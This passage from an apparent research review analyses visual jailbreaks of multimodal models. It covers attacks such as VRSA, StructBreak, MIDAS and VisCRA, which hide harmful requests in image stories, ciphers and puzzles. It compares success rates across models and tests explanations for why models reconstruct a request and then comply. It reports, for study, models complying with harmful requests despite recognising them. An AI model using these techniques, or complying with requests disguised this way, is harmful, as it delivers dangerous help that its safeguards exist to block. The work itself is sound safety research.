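VRSA had the highest score on every model, but its advantage over FigStep was larger on models that better resisted requests in plain lettering. Qwen3-VL-8B complied with few of FigStep's requests but most of VRSA's. LLaVA-NeXT complied with most requests from both, so hiding them in a story helped the attacker little.

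The extra work on coherence explains only part of VRSA's success. In a test on GPT-4o with the 50 requests about illegal activities, a basic picture sequence already succeeded on 24, and the full attack succeeded on 33. The ASR rose with the number of pictures but fell once the sequence became too long, another sign that a model can fail to reconstruct a request split into too many parts.

Since VRSA adds captions to its pictures, the model might simply be reading the request. The team tested this with the same 50 requests and the same model:

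| Version of VRSA | ASR on GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|
| Pictures with captions | 66 |
| Pictures alone | 52 |
| Captions alone, on a white background | 12 |

On these figures, the attack depends mostly on the pictures, while the captions help the model follow the story. The attack still succeeded on 26 of the 50 requests without captions, but on only 6 without pictures.

However, the team writes that the steep drop occurs with pictures alone, which contradicts these figures. If the two rows were swapped by mistake, captions would account for most of the attack's success. The figures are probably right as printed, because captions on a white background look much like a FigStep image, and FigStep succeeded on only 6% of the same category with GPT-4o, close to the 12% for captions alone.

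Even so, this test doesn't show that a story needs pictures, because it didn't include the story as typed text. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) compares three-panel comics with typed versions of their stories. The first two panels introduce a character and a situation. The third contains the harmful goal, for instance as the title of an article the character is writing, and the model has to complete the story.

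Text retellings of the comics kept much of their effect, and on some models they worked as well or better. Tan and colleagues conclude that models are vulnerable mainly to being asked to continue a story and play a role, and that pictures strengthen the effect on only some models.

A further comparison supports their conclusion. The harmful goal is readable in the comic, so the attack doesn't depend on hiding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with about 4% of the same goals when the researchers wrote them on unrelated pictures, and with 24.0% to 78.5% when they put them in comics, depending on what the character was producing. GPT-5 complied with about 2% on unrelated pictures and 2.0% to 19.0% in comics.

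Splitting the request across pictures may help hide it, but some of VRSA's success could come from the story itself.

### Nine relations between images

A story in order is one way to connect several images. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies these connections into nine relations in four groups. Its benchmark, MIR-SafetyBench, contains 2,676 tasks based on 600 harmful questions, and each task uses two to four images.

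| Group | Relation | How the images convey the request |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Continuity | They show an event unfolding, and the model adds the details |
| Temporal | Jump | They show the beginning and the end, and the model works out the middle |
| Spatial | Juxtaposition | They show two separate scenes, and the model works out what links them |
| Spatial | Embedding | They place a harmful item in a harmless or official-looking setting |
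| Semantic | Relevance | They hide a harmful item among similar harmless ones, and the model treats them all alike |
| Semantic | Complementarity | They show pieces of one picture, and the model reassembles it |
| Logical | Analogy | They pair a harmless subject with a harmful one, and the model applies the same technique to both |
| Logical | Causality | They show an outcome, and the model works out how to reach it |
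| Logical | Decomposition | They divide a goal into innocent-looking questions, and the model combines the answers |

For a temporal jump, the images might show a kettle full of limescale and then the same kettle clean, with a question about what happened in between. A causality prompt would need only the image of the clean kettle.

Some of MIR-SafetyBench's nine relations don't require the model to infer missing content. Complementarity gives it every piece of the picture to put together, and in relevance and embedding the harmful item is present but inconspicuous. The images also contain written keywords, so the benchmark, like VRSA, doesn't test inference from pictures alone.

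Chen and colleagues tested 19 models and report that relations requiring more abstract, multi-step thinking are consistently more dangerous, but their results only partly support this. Decomposition had the highest attack success rate on nine of the 13 open models, which fits the claim. But on all four closed reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1), temporal continuity succeeded most often and analogy least often. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, continuity succeeded on 61.51% of tasks and analogy on 27.36%.

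Analogy requires at least as much abstraction as a sequence of events, so abstraction alone can't explain this difference. It may be because this kind of analogy places the harmful subject beside a harmless one, where a capable model can recognise it, while a sequence of events can leave the harmful subject implied until the model starts to fill in the details.

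## Why the model answers after it has recovered the request

In a successful cipher attack, the model writes out the harmful request it has decoded and then answers it, though it might well have refused the same request if a user had typed it. In tests by Azulay and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash complied with few of the requests that FigStep displayed in plain lettering but with nearly all of those in the visual cipher. Decoding adds nothing to the request, so something about the way it arrived must have made the model less likely to refuse.

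There are four main explanations. Safety training on text may not carry over to visual input. The harmful meaning may appear after the point where the model usually determines whether to refuse. Solving the puzzle may draw the model's attention away from safety. Or the model may recognise the harm and comply anyway. More than one of these could be true, and different attacks may work for different reasons.

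### How researchers look inside a model

A language model represents each token as a vector, which each layer of the model updates in turn. The last layer's vector for the latest token determines which token comes next. Anyone with a copy of an open model can record these vectors and look for patterns in them.

The refusal direction is a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. Researchers find it by subtracting one average from another:

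refusal direction = average vector for harmful prompts − average vector for harmless prompts

They then measure how closely the vector for a new prompt aligns with that direction, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When the similarity is high, the model normally refuses.

The logit lens shows roughly what a model would write if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It takes the vector at that layer and applies the conversion the model normally uses at its last layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a picture shows a loaf of bread on a stove in place of a kettle, "bread" might score high in one layer and "kettle" in a later one.

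Attention entropy measures how spread out a model's attention is. To produce a token, the model gives each token in its context a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ

Attention fixed on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and attention spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits.

These probes only record activity. To show that the activity causes a refusal or an answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

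### Safety training that does not reach pictures

If there is a training gap, the same harmful content should produce a weaker refusal signal in a picture than in text. Azulay and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-VL-32B. They computed the model's refusal direction and compared the signal at the end of four kinds of prompt. In the late layers, openly harmful text produced the strongest signal, and openly harmful images produced a moderate one.

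An image may weaken refusal even when it is blank. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) added a blank image to harmful text prompts from HADES. The attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose by 28.13%, apparently meaning percentage points. A blank image contains no hidden request or puzzle, so the presence of visual input alone seems to have made this older model less likely to refuse.

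The results on Claude Haiku 4.5 also fit a training gap between text and pictures, since the model complied far more often with the visual cipher than with the text one. But such a gap can't explain why the text cipher worked almost as well as the visual one on Gemini 3 Flash.

The other two kinds of prompt in the Qwen3-VL-32B test, the object replacement attack and its text version, also produced a much weaker refusal signal than openly harmful images did. Disguising the request therefore weakened the signal in text as well as in images.

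Chen and colleagues, who built MIR-SafetyBench, presented each of 546 harmful questions both through a single image, in the style of MM-SafetyBench, and through several related images. The ASR was higher with several images on all five models they tested, rising from 19.4% to 65.2% on GPT-4o and from 26.6% to 59.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison favours the multi-image versions, because the team had refined those against a test model until they drew harmful answers and describes no such step for the single images. Even so, increases this large suggest that the ASR depends on how the request is hidden, and not only on its being in a picture.

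A training gap also doesn't explain why the model answers after it has recovered the request. Once the model has written "How do I descale a blue kettle?", the request is text, so safety training on text should apply, unless it works less well on words the model has written itself.

### Harmful meaning that appears too late

"Too late" could mean that the harmful meaning forms in a late layer, after earlier layers have determined whether the model will refuse, or that it appears late in the answer, after the model has begun to comply.

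Azulay and colleagues suggest the first. In Qwen3-VL-32B, object replacement nearly eliminated the refusal signal in the late layers, where it normally peaks. They then used the logit lens on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B while it named the object in a picture in one word. They tested 20 pictures of dangerous objects and 20 copies with a harmless object substituted.

With the edited pictures, scores for the harmless words rose in the early and middle layers, then dropped sharply and recovered only in the final layer. Between the drop and the recovery, words for the dangerous object scored high. When the researchers mapped the scores onto the picture, the harmless words clustered on the substitute object and the dangerous ones on its surroundings. In the kettle example, "bread" would match the loaf, and "kettle" would match the stove and the teapot.

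The model had therefore inferred the dangerous object from the scene, although the refusal signal was almost absent. Azulay and colleagues propose that the model determines what to write after a refusal checkpoint has passed. They call these results preliminary. The two probes used different models and prompts, so they don't show harmful meaning and a missing refusal signal in the same run. Naming an object is also a harmless task that gives a model little reason to refuse. And even if the lens finds an object's name in a layer, the model may not have connected that object with a rule against discussing it.

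The order of the layers doesn't clearly support the proposal either. The dangerous words were readable from the middle layers onwards, and the refusal signal normally peaks in the late layers, which suggests the meaning was available early enough to trigger a refusal.

A simpler explanation for the weak refusal signal is that the researchers measured it before the model had worked out the request. They took it from the last three tokens of the prompt, when the model had written nothing. All four of their attacks tell the model to decode the request first and answer it afterwards, so much of the decoding may happen as it writes its response. A measurement taken just after the model has written out the request would be more informative.

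Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with StructBreak, the attack that lays a request out as a diagram. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, openly harmful text matched the refusal direction strongly, while the diagrams' cosine similarity to that direction was near zero. Yet StructBreak succeeded on only 16% of requests with Llama, so the missing signal didn't reliably lead to compliance. In the other cases, the model must have refused later, misunderstood the diagram or given a harmless answer for some other reason.

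A model may also get little practice at stopping once it has begun to help, because in ordinary refusal training the refusal comes straight after the prompt. An attack could exploit this by keeping the harmful words out of the opening lines of the answer.

Liu and colleagues, who developed MIDAS, measured how far into each response to HADES requests the harmful words appeared. On average, they appeared 48% of the way through for VisCRA, which covers part of a picture, and 65% of the way through for MIDAS, which spreads fragments over several puzzles. MIDAS also produced much longer reasoning, about 3,195 tokens compared with 420 for VisCRA. Since MIDAS succeeds more often, the team concludes that long reasoning and the late appearance of harmful words weaken the model's safety mechanisms.

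Harmful words scattered evenly through a response would have an average position of 50%, so VisCRA's figure shows no delay, yet VisCRA often succeeds. MIDAS pushes the harmful words towards the end, but an average over all of them can't show when the first one appeared, which is what matters if the model's opening lines determine whether the attack succeeds. MIDAS also differs from VisCRA in giving the model a role and pressing it to comply. Comparing the two attacks therefore shows only a correlation. Showing that position matters would require moving the harmful words earlier or later within a single attack.

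Models can also stop partway, as some did in Sima and colleagues' experiment with uncovered pictures. A timing failure can therefore make refusal less likely without ruling it out.

### Attention taken up by the puzzle

Luo and colleagues attribute StructBreak's success to an attention failure. To check that the diagram did more than distract the model, they typed the rewritten requests as text and paired them with unrelated photographs. On GPT-5, the attack succeeded 38% of the time with the text alone, 28% with a photograph added and 95% with the diagram.

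The effect of the photographs varied by model. They lowered the ASR by 19 points on GPT-4o and 18 on Claude Sonnet 4, but raised it by 17 on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 8 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average ASR fell from 51.7% to 47.8%, so an irrelevant picture can't account for StructBreak's average of 92.0%.

However, the control doesn't show that attention is the reason. With the photographs, the harmful request stayed in the text. The diagrams both gave the model more work and took the request out of the text, and either change could have raised the ASR. A fairer control would put a complicated but harmless diagram beside the typed request, which would add the work without hiding the request.

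Luo and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B as each model began its answer. With a StructBreak diagram, the share of attention on the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, fell almost to zero. In the first layers of the Qwen model, the picture received about six times as much attention as the system prompt.

Part of that drop may occur because attention weights add up to 1, so a picture that contributes hundreds of visual tokens tends to leave a smaller share for everything else. A harmless diagram of the same size might have the same effect. The measurement is therefore evidence of an attention failure only to the extent that the results for harmful diagrams differ from those for the harmless diagrams that Luo and colleagues included among their controls.

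Luo and colleagues offer attention patterns in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B as evidence that StructBreak overloads models. But StructBreak had its lowest success rates on these two models, 57% and 16% of requests respectively, and they explain this by saying that small models can't process the diagrams deeply enough to become overloaded. The two claims can't both be true of the same inputs unless the overload is only partial.

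MIR-SafetyBench (Chen et al.) compared attention entropy in safe and unsafe answers from four open models, two of which write out their reasoning. When the input contained several images, unsafe answers had lower entropy on average, meaning attention was more concentrated. The difference extended across many layers in the two ordinary chat models, but appeared mostly early in the response in the two reasoning models. There was no clear pattern with single images. Safe and unsafe answers were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference.

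Chen and colleagues suggest that the models focused on solving the task rather than on safety, though they call the evidence correlational. Their breakdown of the safe answers suggests another explanation. In all four models, fewer than 5% of the safe answers were refusals, and between 72% and 90% were vague or general and avoided the harmful details. The entropy comparison is therefore mainly between specific answers and vague ones, and writing specific instructions may require more concentrated attention. Comparing specific answers to harmful questions with equally specific answers to harmless ones would test this.

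The two teams also describe overload in nearly opposite terms. Chen and colleagues link unsafe answers to concentrated attention. Luo and colleagues found that StructBreak concentrated attention in the first layers of the Qwen model and then spread it out. They also found that it spread attention more widely in the deep layers of the Llama model than openly harmful text did. The measurements are compatible, because one compares answers and the other compares inputs. But if both concentrated and scattered attention count as signs of overload, we can't use entropy to tell whether overload has occurred. The theory would have to predict which layers should change and in which direction.

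### Recognising the harm and answering anyway

A model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one should process it much as it processes harmless requests. Wei and colleagues tested this in three open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. They recorded the models' internal activity on 3,000 ordinary image-and-text prompts and 7,290 harmful ones from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, then divided the harmful prompts into those the model refused and those it answered.

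The three groups formed separate clusters. The main axis of variation separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, whether or not the model had refused them, and the next axis separated refused prompts from answered ones. A simple classifier could also sort the prompts into the three groups almost perfectly from the middle and deep layers. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harmful intent but fail to refuse.

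Wei and colleagues also found that a substantial share of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. Chen and colleagues read harmful answers by hand and likewise found that some raised safety concerns and then gave the harmful procedure. But Wei and colleagues identified warnings with a list of phrases that includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which can appear in almost any answer, so their count may be too high. In an example they print, the warning comes in the last lines, after the harmful content. A warning there shows that the model had detected the danger by the end of the answer, which would also fit a timing failure.

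The harmless and harmful prompts may separate partly because they came from different sources. The harmless ones came from a standard training collection, and the harmful ones from two attack benchmarks with their own styles of picture and question, so a classifier could learn to recognise the benchmarks instead of the harm. Harmless prompts in the benchmarks' format would be a better comparison.

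Most of this evidence also concerns requests that nobody had hidden. The prompts behind the three clusters had openly harmful text, so the models had nothing to reconstruct. Wei and colleagues chose such prompts deliberately. Earlier studies by Guo and colleagues (2024) and Zou and colleagues (2025) had moved the harmful intent into the picture and found that models struggled to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues object that rewriting the text may itself change the model's behaviour, and that a picture can't easily convey an abstract harm such as fraud. Both objections are reasonable, but reconstruction jailbreaks also rewrite the text and leave the intent unclear, so the earlier finding may describe them better.

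Wei and colleagues also ran several tests on prompts whose harmful intent was only in the image. A substantial share of the harmful answers to these prompts contained phrases from the warning list too. In another test, the researchers defined a jailbreak direction, which points from the average refused prompt to the average answered one. This direction separated refused from answered prompts well even when the intent was only in the image, scoring above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The separation shows that refusing and answering involve different internal activity, but not that the model had recognised the harm in the prompts it answered.

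Experiments on the same direction also show that it influences whether LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses. When the researchers added activity along it, 67.7% to 80.1% of the harmful prompts that the model had refused became successful jailbreaks. When they removed activity along it, the ASR fell, and they built a defence on this effect. These experiments don't establish why a hidden request would push the model along this direction. A training gap, a timing failure or an attention failure could each be the cause.

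Wei and colleagues' findings are compatible with the weak refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B, because a model could represent harm in one pattern of activity and trigger refusal through another. If so, the model would recognize harm without refusing when the first pattern fails to activate the second.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decoding attack is the best place to start, because researchers can see when the model has recovered the request. They would keep only the attempts in which the model wrote out the request correctly, pause the model there, and then change one thing at a time.

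| Change or measurement | Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the picture cipher with an identical text cipher | Compliance falls | Training gap |
| Keep the pictures, but send the decoded request as a new message from the user | Compliance falls | Timing failure |
| Keep the request in the same place, but let the model copy it from a picture instead of decoding it | Compliance falls | Attention failure |
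| Measure signs of harm and refusal just after the model writes the request | Harm signal strong, refusal signal weak | Recognition without refusal |

The harm signal would have to come from a classifier trained on harmful and harmless requests in the same cipher, so that it couldn't rely on format. Researchers could then strengthen that signal and let the model continue. The original signal was probably too weak if the model then refused, but better recognition alone wouldn't fix the problem if it still complied.

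Azulay and colleagues' comparison of visual and text ciphers comes close to the first row, although they couldn't confirm that the model had solved every puzzle it refused. The first three changes require only the model's answers, so outside researchers could try versions of them on closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The internal measurements require an open model or the developer's cooperation.

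## Whether stronger visual reasoners are more exposed

A reconstruction jailbreak works only on a model that can recover the request, so a model that reads pictures poorly has some accidental protection. Better visual reasoning removes that protection, but a model that recovers more requests may also refuse more of them, so it is not necessarily more exposed overall. Sima and colleagues nevertheless describe a fundamental tradeoff, in which models become more vulnerable as their visual reasoning improves.

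### Models before and after reasoning training

The most direct comparison is between an open model and a version of it trained further to reason. Sima and colleagues tested four such versions with the original HADES and MM-SafetyBench attacks and with their own attack, VisCRA. The table gives the ASR in per cent and lists each base model above the versions built on it.

| Model | HADES, original attack | HADES, VisCRA | MM-SafetyBench, original attack | MM-SafetyBench, VisCRA |
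|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base) | 30.27 | 79.73 | 49.73 | 84.62 |
| R1-Onevision | 65.06 | 83.20 | 75.89 | 80.84 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | 32.20 | 79.33 | 50.94 | 84.35 |
| InternVL2.5 (base) | 26.27 | 61.20 | 33.50 | 67.21 |
| MM-Eureka-InternVL | 34.55 | 66.27 | 44.09 | 75.57 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision (base) | 3.20 | 69.47 | 22.13 | 76.93 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 25.33 | 79.87 | 63.37 | 83.94 |

Under the original HADES attack, R1-Onevision complied with more than twice as many requests as its base model, and LLaVA-CoT with about eight times as many. But MM-Eureka-Qwen, which started from the same model as R1-Onevision, complied at a rate less than 2 points higher than that model's. Reasoning training can apparently leave a model's exposure almost unchanged.

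The gaps are also larger when the attack requires less visual reasoning. With the original attacks, success rates against the four reasoning versions averaged 17 points higher than against their base models on HADES and 20 points higher on MM-SafetyBench. With VisCRA, the averages were about 5 and 3 points. The original HADES images show the harm openly, while VisCRA requires the model to work out what a patch is hiding. If better visual reasoning caused the extra exposure, we would expect the larger gap with VisCRA. Some of the narrowing must be a ceiling effect, since VisCRA already succeeded on 61% to 85% of requests with the base models. Still, the large gaps with the original attacks seem to come more from the reasoning versions refusing less often than from their being better at recovering hidden content.

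*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven reasoning models with their base models on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreaKV, another collection of jailbreaks. The reasoning models' ASR was 11.53 points higher on average. LLaVA-CoT's ASR was 28 to 34 points higher, and without that model the average difference would be 8.4 points. The ASR of MM-Eureka, here built on InternVL2.5, was less than 1 point higher on two of the benchmarks and 3 points lower on the third.

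MIR-SafetyBench resembles reconstruction jailbreaks more closely because it uses several related images to convey each request. Chen and colleagues tested two pairs of models on its 2,676 tasks. The thinking version of Kimi-VL reached 78.21%, compared with 74.74% for the ordinary version. Skywork-R1V3-38B reached 85.31%, compared with 81.43% for its base model, InternVL3-38B. With this many tasks, differences of 3 to 4 points are probably not due to chance, but they are much smaller than R1-Onevision's 35-point rise on HADES.

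### Reasoning or the extra fine-tuning

These comparisons change two things at once, because the reasoning version writes out intermediate steps and has also had further training. Such training can weaken refusals even when it is unrelated to safety.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) cites earlier findings that supervised fine-tuning often makes text models less safe, even when the data seems harmless. The paper tests reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when an automatic check confirms its answer, such as the result of a maths problem. Across five adversarial safety benchmarks, models trained this way kept their safeguards while their reasoning improved. The paper also cites studies in which other reinforcement learning made models less safe, so the choice of reward may matter.

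The vision-language results fit this pattern loosely. LLaVA-CoT learned from written examples of step-by-step reasoning, whereas MM-Eureka learned through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. But in Sima and colleagues' tests with the original attacks, MM-Eureka-InternVL rose by 8 to 11 points over its base model. Lou and colleagues, using a different judge, found a rise of only 0.5 points on MM-SafetyBench for what appears to be the same model. With so few model pairs and such inconsistent results, we can't attribute much to the training method alone.

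Reasoning training may not make a model better at reading images. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-VL with reasoning models on four tests of perception. The base model scored highest, models trained only by reinforcement learning came next, and models given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning scored lowest. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. If a model reads images less accurately after reasoning training, a higher attack success rate (ASR) is hard to attribute to better reconstruction of the harmful request.

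Lou and colleagues also replaced the pictures with written captions. On MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-CoT's ASR was 34 points above that of its Llama base with pictures, but the gap was less than 2 points with captions. On JailBreaKV, LLaVA-CoT's ASR was 28 points higher than the base model's with pictures and 4 points lower with captions, mainly because the base model's ASR rose from 5.71% to 44.29%. The base model's resistance apparently depended on the presence of a picture, and the training that produced LLaVA-CoT removed most of that resistance. Training could weaken refusal in this way without improving reasoning. By contrast, R1-Onevision's ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 13 points above its base model's with pictures and 17 points above with captions, so it had become more compliant with text as well.

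Lou and colleagues judged the reasoning and the final answer separately for five models on FigStep. They report that, depending on the model, 65% to 80% of answers were harmful after harmless reasoning, compared with 75% to 91% after harmful reasoning. Harmful answers were somewhat more common after harmful reasoning, but they were common without it too, which suggests that harmful reasoning is often not what leads these models to comply.

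A cleaner test keeps the parameters fixed and switches the written reasoning on and off. Qwen3, a family of text models from Alibaba, allows this. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that, on 2,000 harmful queries, switching reasoning on produced more harmful answers at every model size, with the widest gap in the largest model. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that text jailbreaks succeeded more often with reasoning on in almost every case.

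*SafeRBench* (2025) used the same switch and found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier, but made mid-sized ones safer and more likely to refuse. Different requests and scoring may explain the disagreement about the mid-sized models.

The switch experiments are the best evidence that reasoning itself can increase exposure, because they use the same model in both conditions, without retraining. But none of them used pictures, so they can't show whether reasoning helps a model recover a request from an image. Developers may also have given the two modes different amounts of safety training, in which case the switch changes more than the reasoning.

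The evidence from tests with images is less consistent. *DeepSight* (2026) reports an average safety rate of 56.33% for reasoning models on multimodal tests, against 53.83% for other models, and says this reverses the text-only result. The two groups contain different models, so the 2.5-point gap may only reflect which models were in each.

Reasoning can also help a model notice a danger that neither the picture nor the text reveals alone. Lou and colleagues tested this with SIUO, a benchmark on which a higher score is safer. Reasoning training clearly improved only Kimi-VL, whose score rose from 25.00 to 35.93. In the researchers' examples, its reasoning version noticed a risk that the base model missed. R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT scored 10 to 13 points below their base models, and the other four models' scores changed by little more than 3 points at most.

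The form of the reasoning seems to matter too. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that work on the image as part of their reasoning. When a model explicitly called an external image tool, jailbreak success fell by around 30% on average in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 35%. They found that calling the tool shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with safety, and experiments that changed this activity directly supported the shift as an explanation. This is a counterexample to the tradeoff, because the models did more with the image and became harder to jailbreak.

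Developers can also train safety and reasoning together. *MSR-Align* (2025) reports that training on examples of safety-focused reasoning raised three vision-language models' safety scores by over 30 points on average without reducing their general reasoning ability. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), which calls the usual loss of safety the "Reasoning Tax", used reinforcement learning to build safety into the reasoning. Its 3-billion-parameter model scored higher on safety and helpfulness than several models more than ten times its size. Both papers evaluate their own methods, but if even part of these gains holds up, the loss of safety results from how developers have trained reasoning models and is not inevitable.

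### Refusal and misunderstanding on MIR-SafetyBench

Chen and colleagues' results show roughly whether a stronger model recovers more requests or refuses fewer, because they used a judge model to sort each model's safe answers into four types:

- a correct refusal declines and explains the harm
- an unexplained refusal declines with a short, generic reply
- a misunderstanding misses the harmful intent and gives an irrelevant answer
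- an evasion shows some grasp of the request but offers only harmless generalities.

Chen and colleagues give each type as a share of the safe answers. To get its share of all tasks, we multiply by the proportion of answers that were safe. LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 46.49%, so 53.51% of its answers were safe:

correct refusals = 0.0182 × 53.51% = 0.97%

misunderstandings = 0.4651 × 53.51% = 24.89%

GPT-5.1 had an ASR of 15.25%, so 84.75% of its answers were safe:

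correct refusals = 0.8713 × 84.75% = 73.84%

misunderstandings = 0.0057 × 84.75% = 0.48%

The table applies the same calculation to ten of the 19 models. All figures are percentages of all tasks.

| Model | ASR | Correct refusal | Unexplained refusal | Misunderstanding | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.49 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 24.9 | 26.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 74.74 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
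| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 78.21 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 18.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.43 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | 85.31 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 12.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.33 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.16 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.15 | 36.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 39.20 | 43.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.25 | 73.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 8.1 |

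LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the 13 open models, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But Gemini correctly refused more than a third of the tasks, while LLaVA-1.5 correctly refused about one in a hundred. LLaVA-1.5 looked relatively safe largely because it failed to follow the tasks.

We can now split each ASR into its two factors, the chance of recovery and the chance of compliance after it. If every answer except a misunderstanding counts as a recovery, then:

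LLaVA-1.5: 0.751 × 0.619 = 0.465

GPT-5.1: 0.995 × 0.153 = 0.152

GPT-5.1 recovered more of the requests than LLaVA-1.5 and complied with far fewer of those it recovered. The estimate is uncertain because a model that gives an evasive answer may have only half understood the request. The gap in compliance is even wider if evasions count as failures of recovery. LLaVA-1.5 then recovered 48.5% of the requests and complied with 96% of those, while GPT-5.1 recovered 91.4% and complied with 17%.

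The same calculation shows how reasoning training affected the two pairs. Kimi-VL's recovery rate rose from 94.6% to 97.8%, while its compliance after recovery rose only from 79.0% to 80.0%. Better recovery accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.5 points by which its ASR rose. This is the effect the tradeoff predicts, but it is small. For Skywork-R1V3, better recovery accounts for only about 1.2 points of the 3.9-point rise, and the rest came from fewer refusals and evasions.

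Better recovery can't add much more to these scores. A model that misunderstands 2% of the tasks can raise its ASR by at most 2 points by understanding all of them. Any larger change has to come from how it responds to the requests it recovers.

Larger and newer models were not always more exposed. The attack success rate (ASR) was 77.80% for InternVL3-8B and 81.43% for the 38B version, but fell to 74.33% for the 78B version. The 78B model understood the tasks slightly better than the 38B model and refused 11.3% of them, compared with 2.3%. Among Google's models, the ASR fell from 64.16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 50.15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39.20% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while correct refusals rose from 24.8% to 43.7%.

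Chen and colleagues accept that exposure doesn't keep rising with ability. They suggest that models near the limit of their abilities become more vulnerable as they improve, while the most capable models find the tasks easy enough to stay safe. The second suggestion is doubtful because, although an easy task gives a model more chance to notice the harm, LLaVA-CoT and R1-Onevision readily complied with requests that were easy to read. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI and Google gave their models more refusal training or added safeguards around them. Sima and colleagues note that o4-mini, the OpenAI reasoning model that best resisted VisCRA, has safety monitors that use reasoning. The benchmark can't separate these explanations, and it may also exaggerate the exposure of some open models, because the team used a small Qwen model to help select tasks.

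### Exposure and the difficulty of the puzzle

Liu and colleagues, who developed MIDAS, varied the difficulty of its visual puzzles and tested each version on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Puzzle difficulty | ASR on Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Main cause of failure, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.67 | Early refusal |
| Medium | 97.96 | Almost no failures |
| Hard | 85.71 | Errors in solving the puzzles |

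Within a single model, there is a tradeoff between reconstruction and concealment. The attack works best at medium difficulty, where the model can only barely solve the puzzle.

The rise from easy to medium is better supported than the fall from medium to hard. The scores are consistent with a test of about 50 requests, so easy and medium differ by roughly 15 requests, while medium and hard differ by about six, which could plausibly be due to chance. Medium was also the attack's default setting, which its developers had presumably chosen because it worked well. They also compared five types of puzzle and argued that moderate difficulty gave the best results, but the success rates ranged only from 87.94% to 91.84%, a difference of about two requests.

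If the peak is real, it could explain why the relation between ability and exposure changes direction. A puzzle that is too hard for a weak model might be just solvable for a stronger one and easy for an even stronger one. The same attack would then become more effective as models improved, and later less effective. But this is an extrapolation, because Liu and colleagues varied the puzzle and not the model. Even if it is correct, the strongest models may still be exposed, since two-thirds of the attacks succeeded even with the easy puzzles. A proper test would give the same puzzles to models that differ in ability but have had the same safety training.

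Results on newer models are mixed. Azulay and colleagues warn that many of their attacks failed because the models' visual reasoning was limited, and that these attacks might become more potent as models improve. In their tests, the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the visual cipher far better than Gemini 3 Flash did, but it complied more often when the attack replaced a word in a picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned to refuse decoded requests without learning to refuse implied ones, or it may be better at working out the missing word. Neither these tests nor Chen and colleagues' include a model released since mid-2026, so they don't show whether the latest models are more or less exposed.

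## How success rates are measured and how far they can be compared

Two teams can run the same attack on a model of the same name and get very different success rates. Sima and colleagues tested VisCRA, which covers part of a picture, on all 750 HADES requests. Liu and colleagues, who developed MIDAS, later tested both VisCRA and the original HADES attack on 249 of those requests. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the four models that appear in both papers.

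| Model | HADES attack, Sima and colleagues | HADES attack, rerun | VisCRA, Sima and colleagues | VisCRA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVQ-Max | 40.13 | 43.37 | 66.27 | 65.87 |
| GPT-4o | 9.60 | 5.62 | 56.60 | 34.28 |
| InternVL2.5 | 26.27 | 14.86 | 61.20 | 19.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.27 | 10.04 | 79.73 | 10.04 |

The two papers report nearly the same success rate for QVQ-Max, but their results for Qwen2.5-VL differ by 70 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-VL, VisCRA added 49 points to the original attack's success rate in one paper and nothing in the other.

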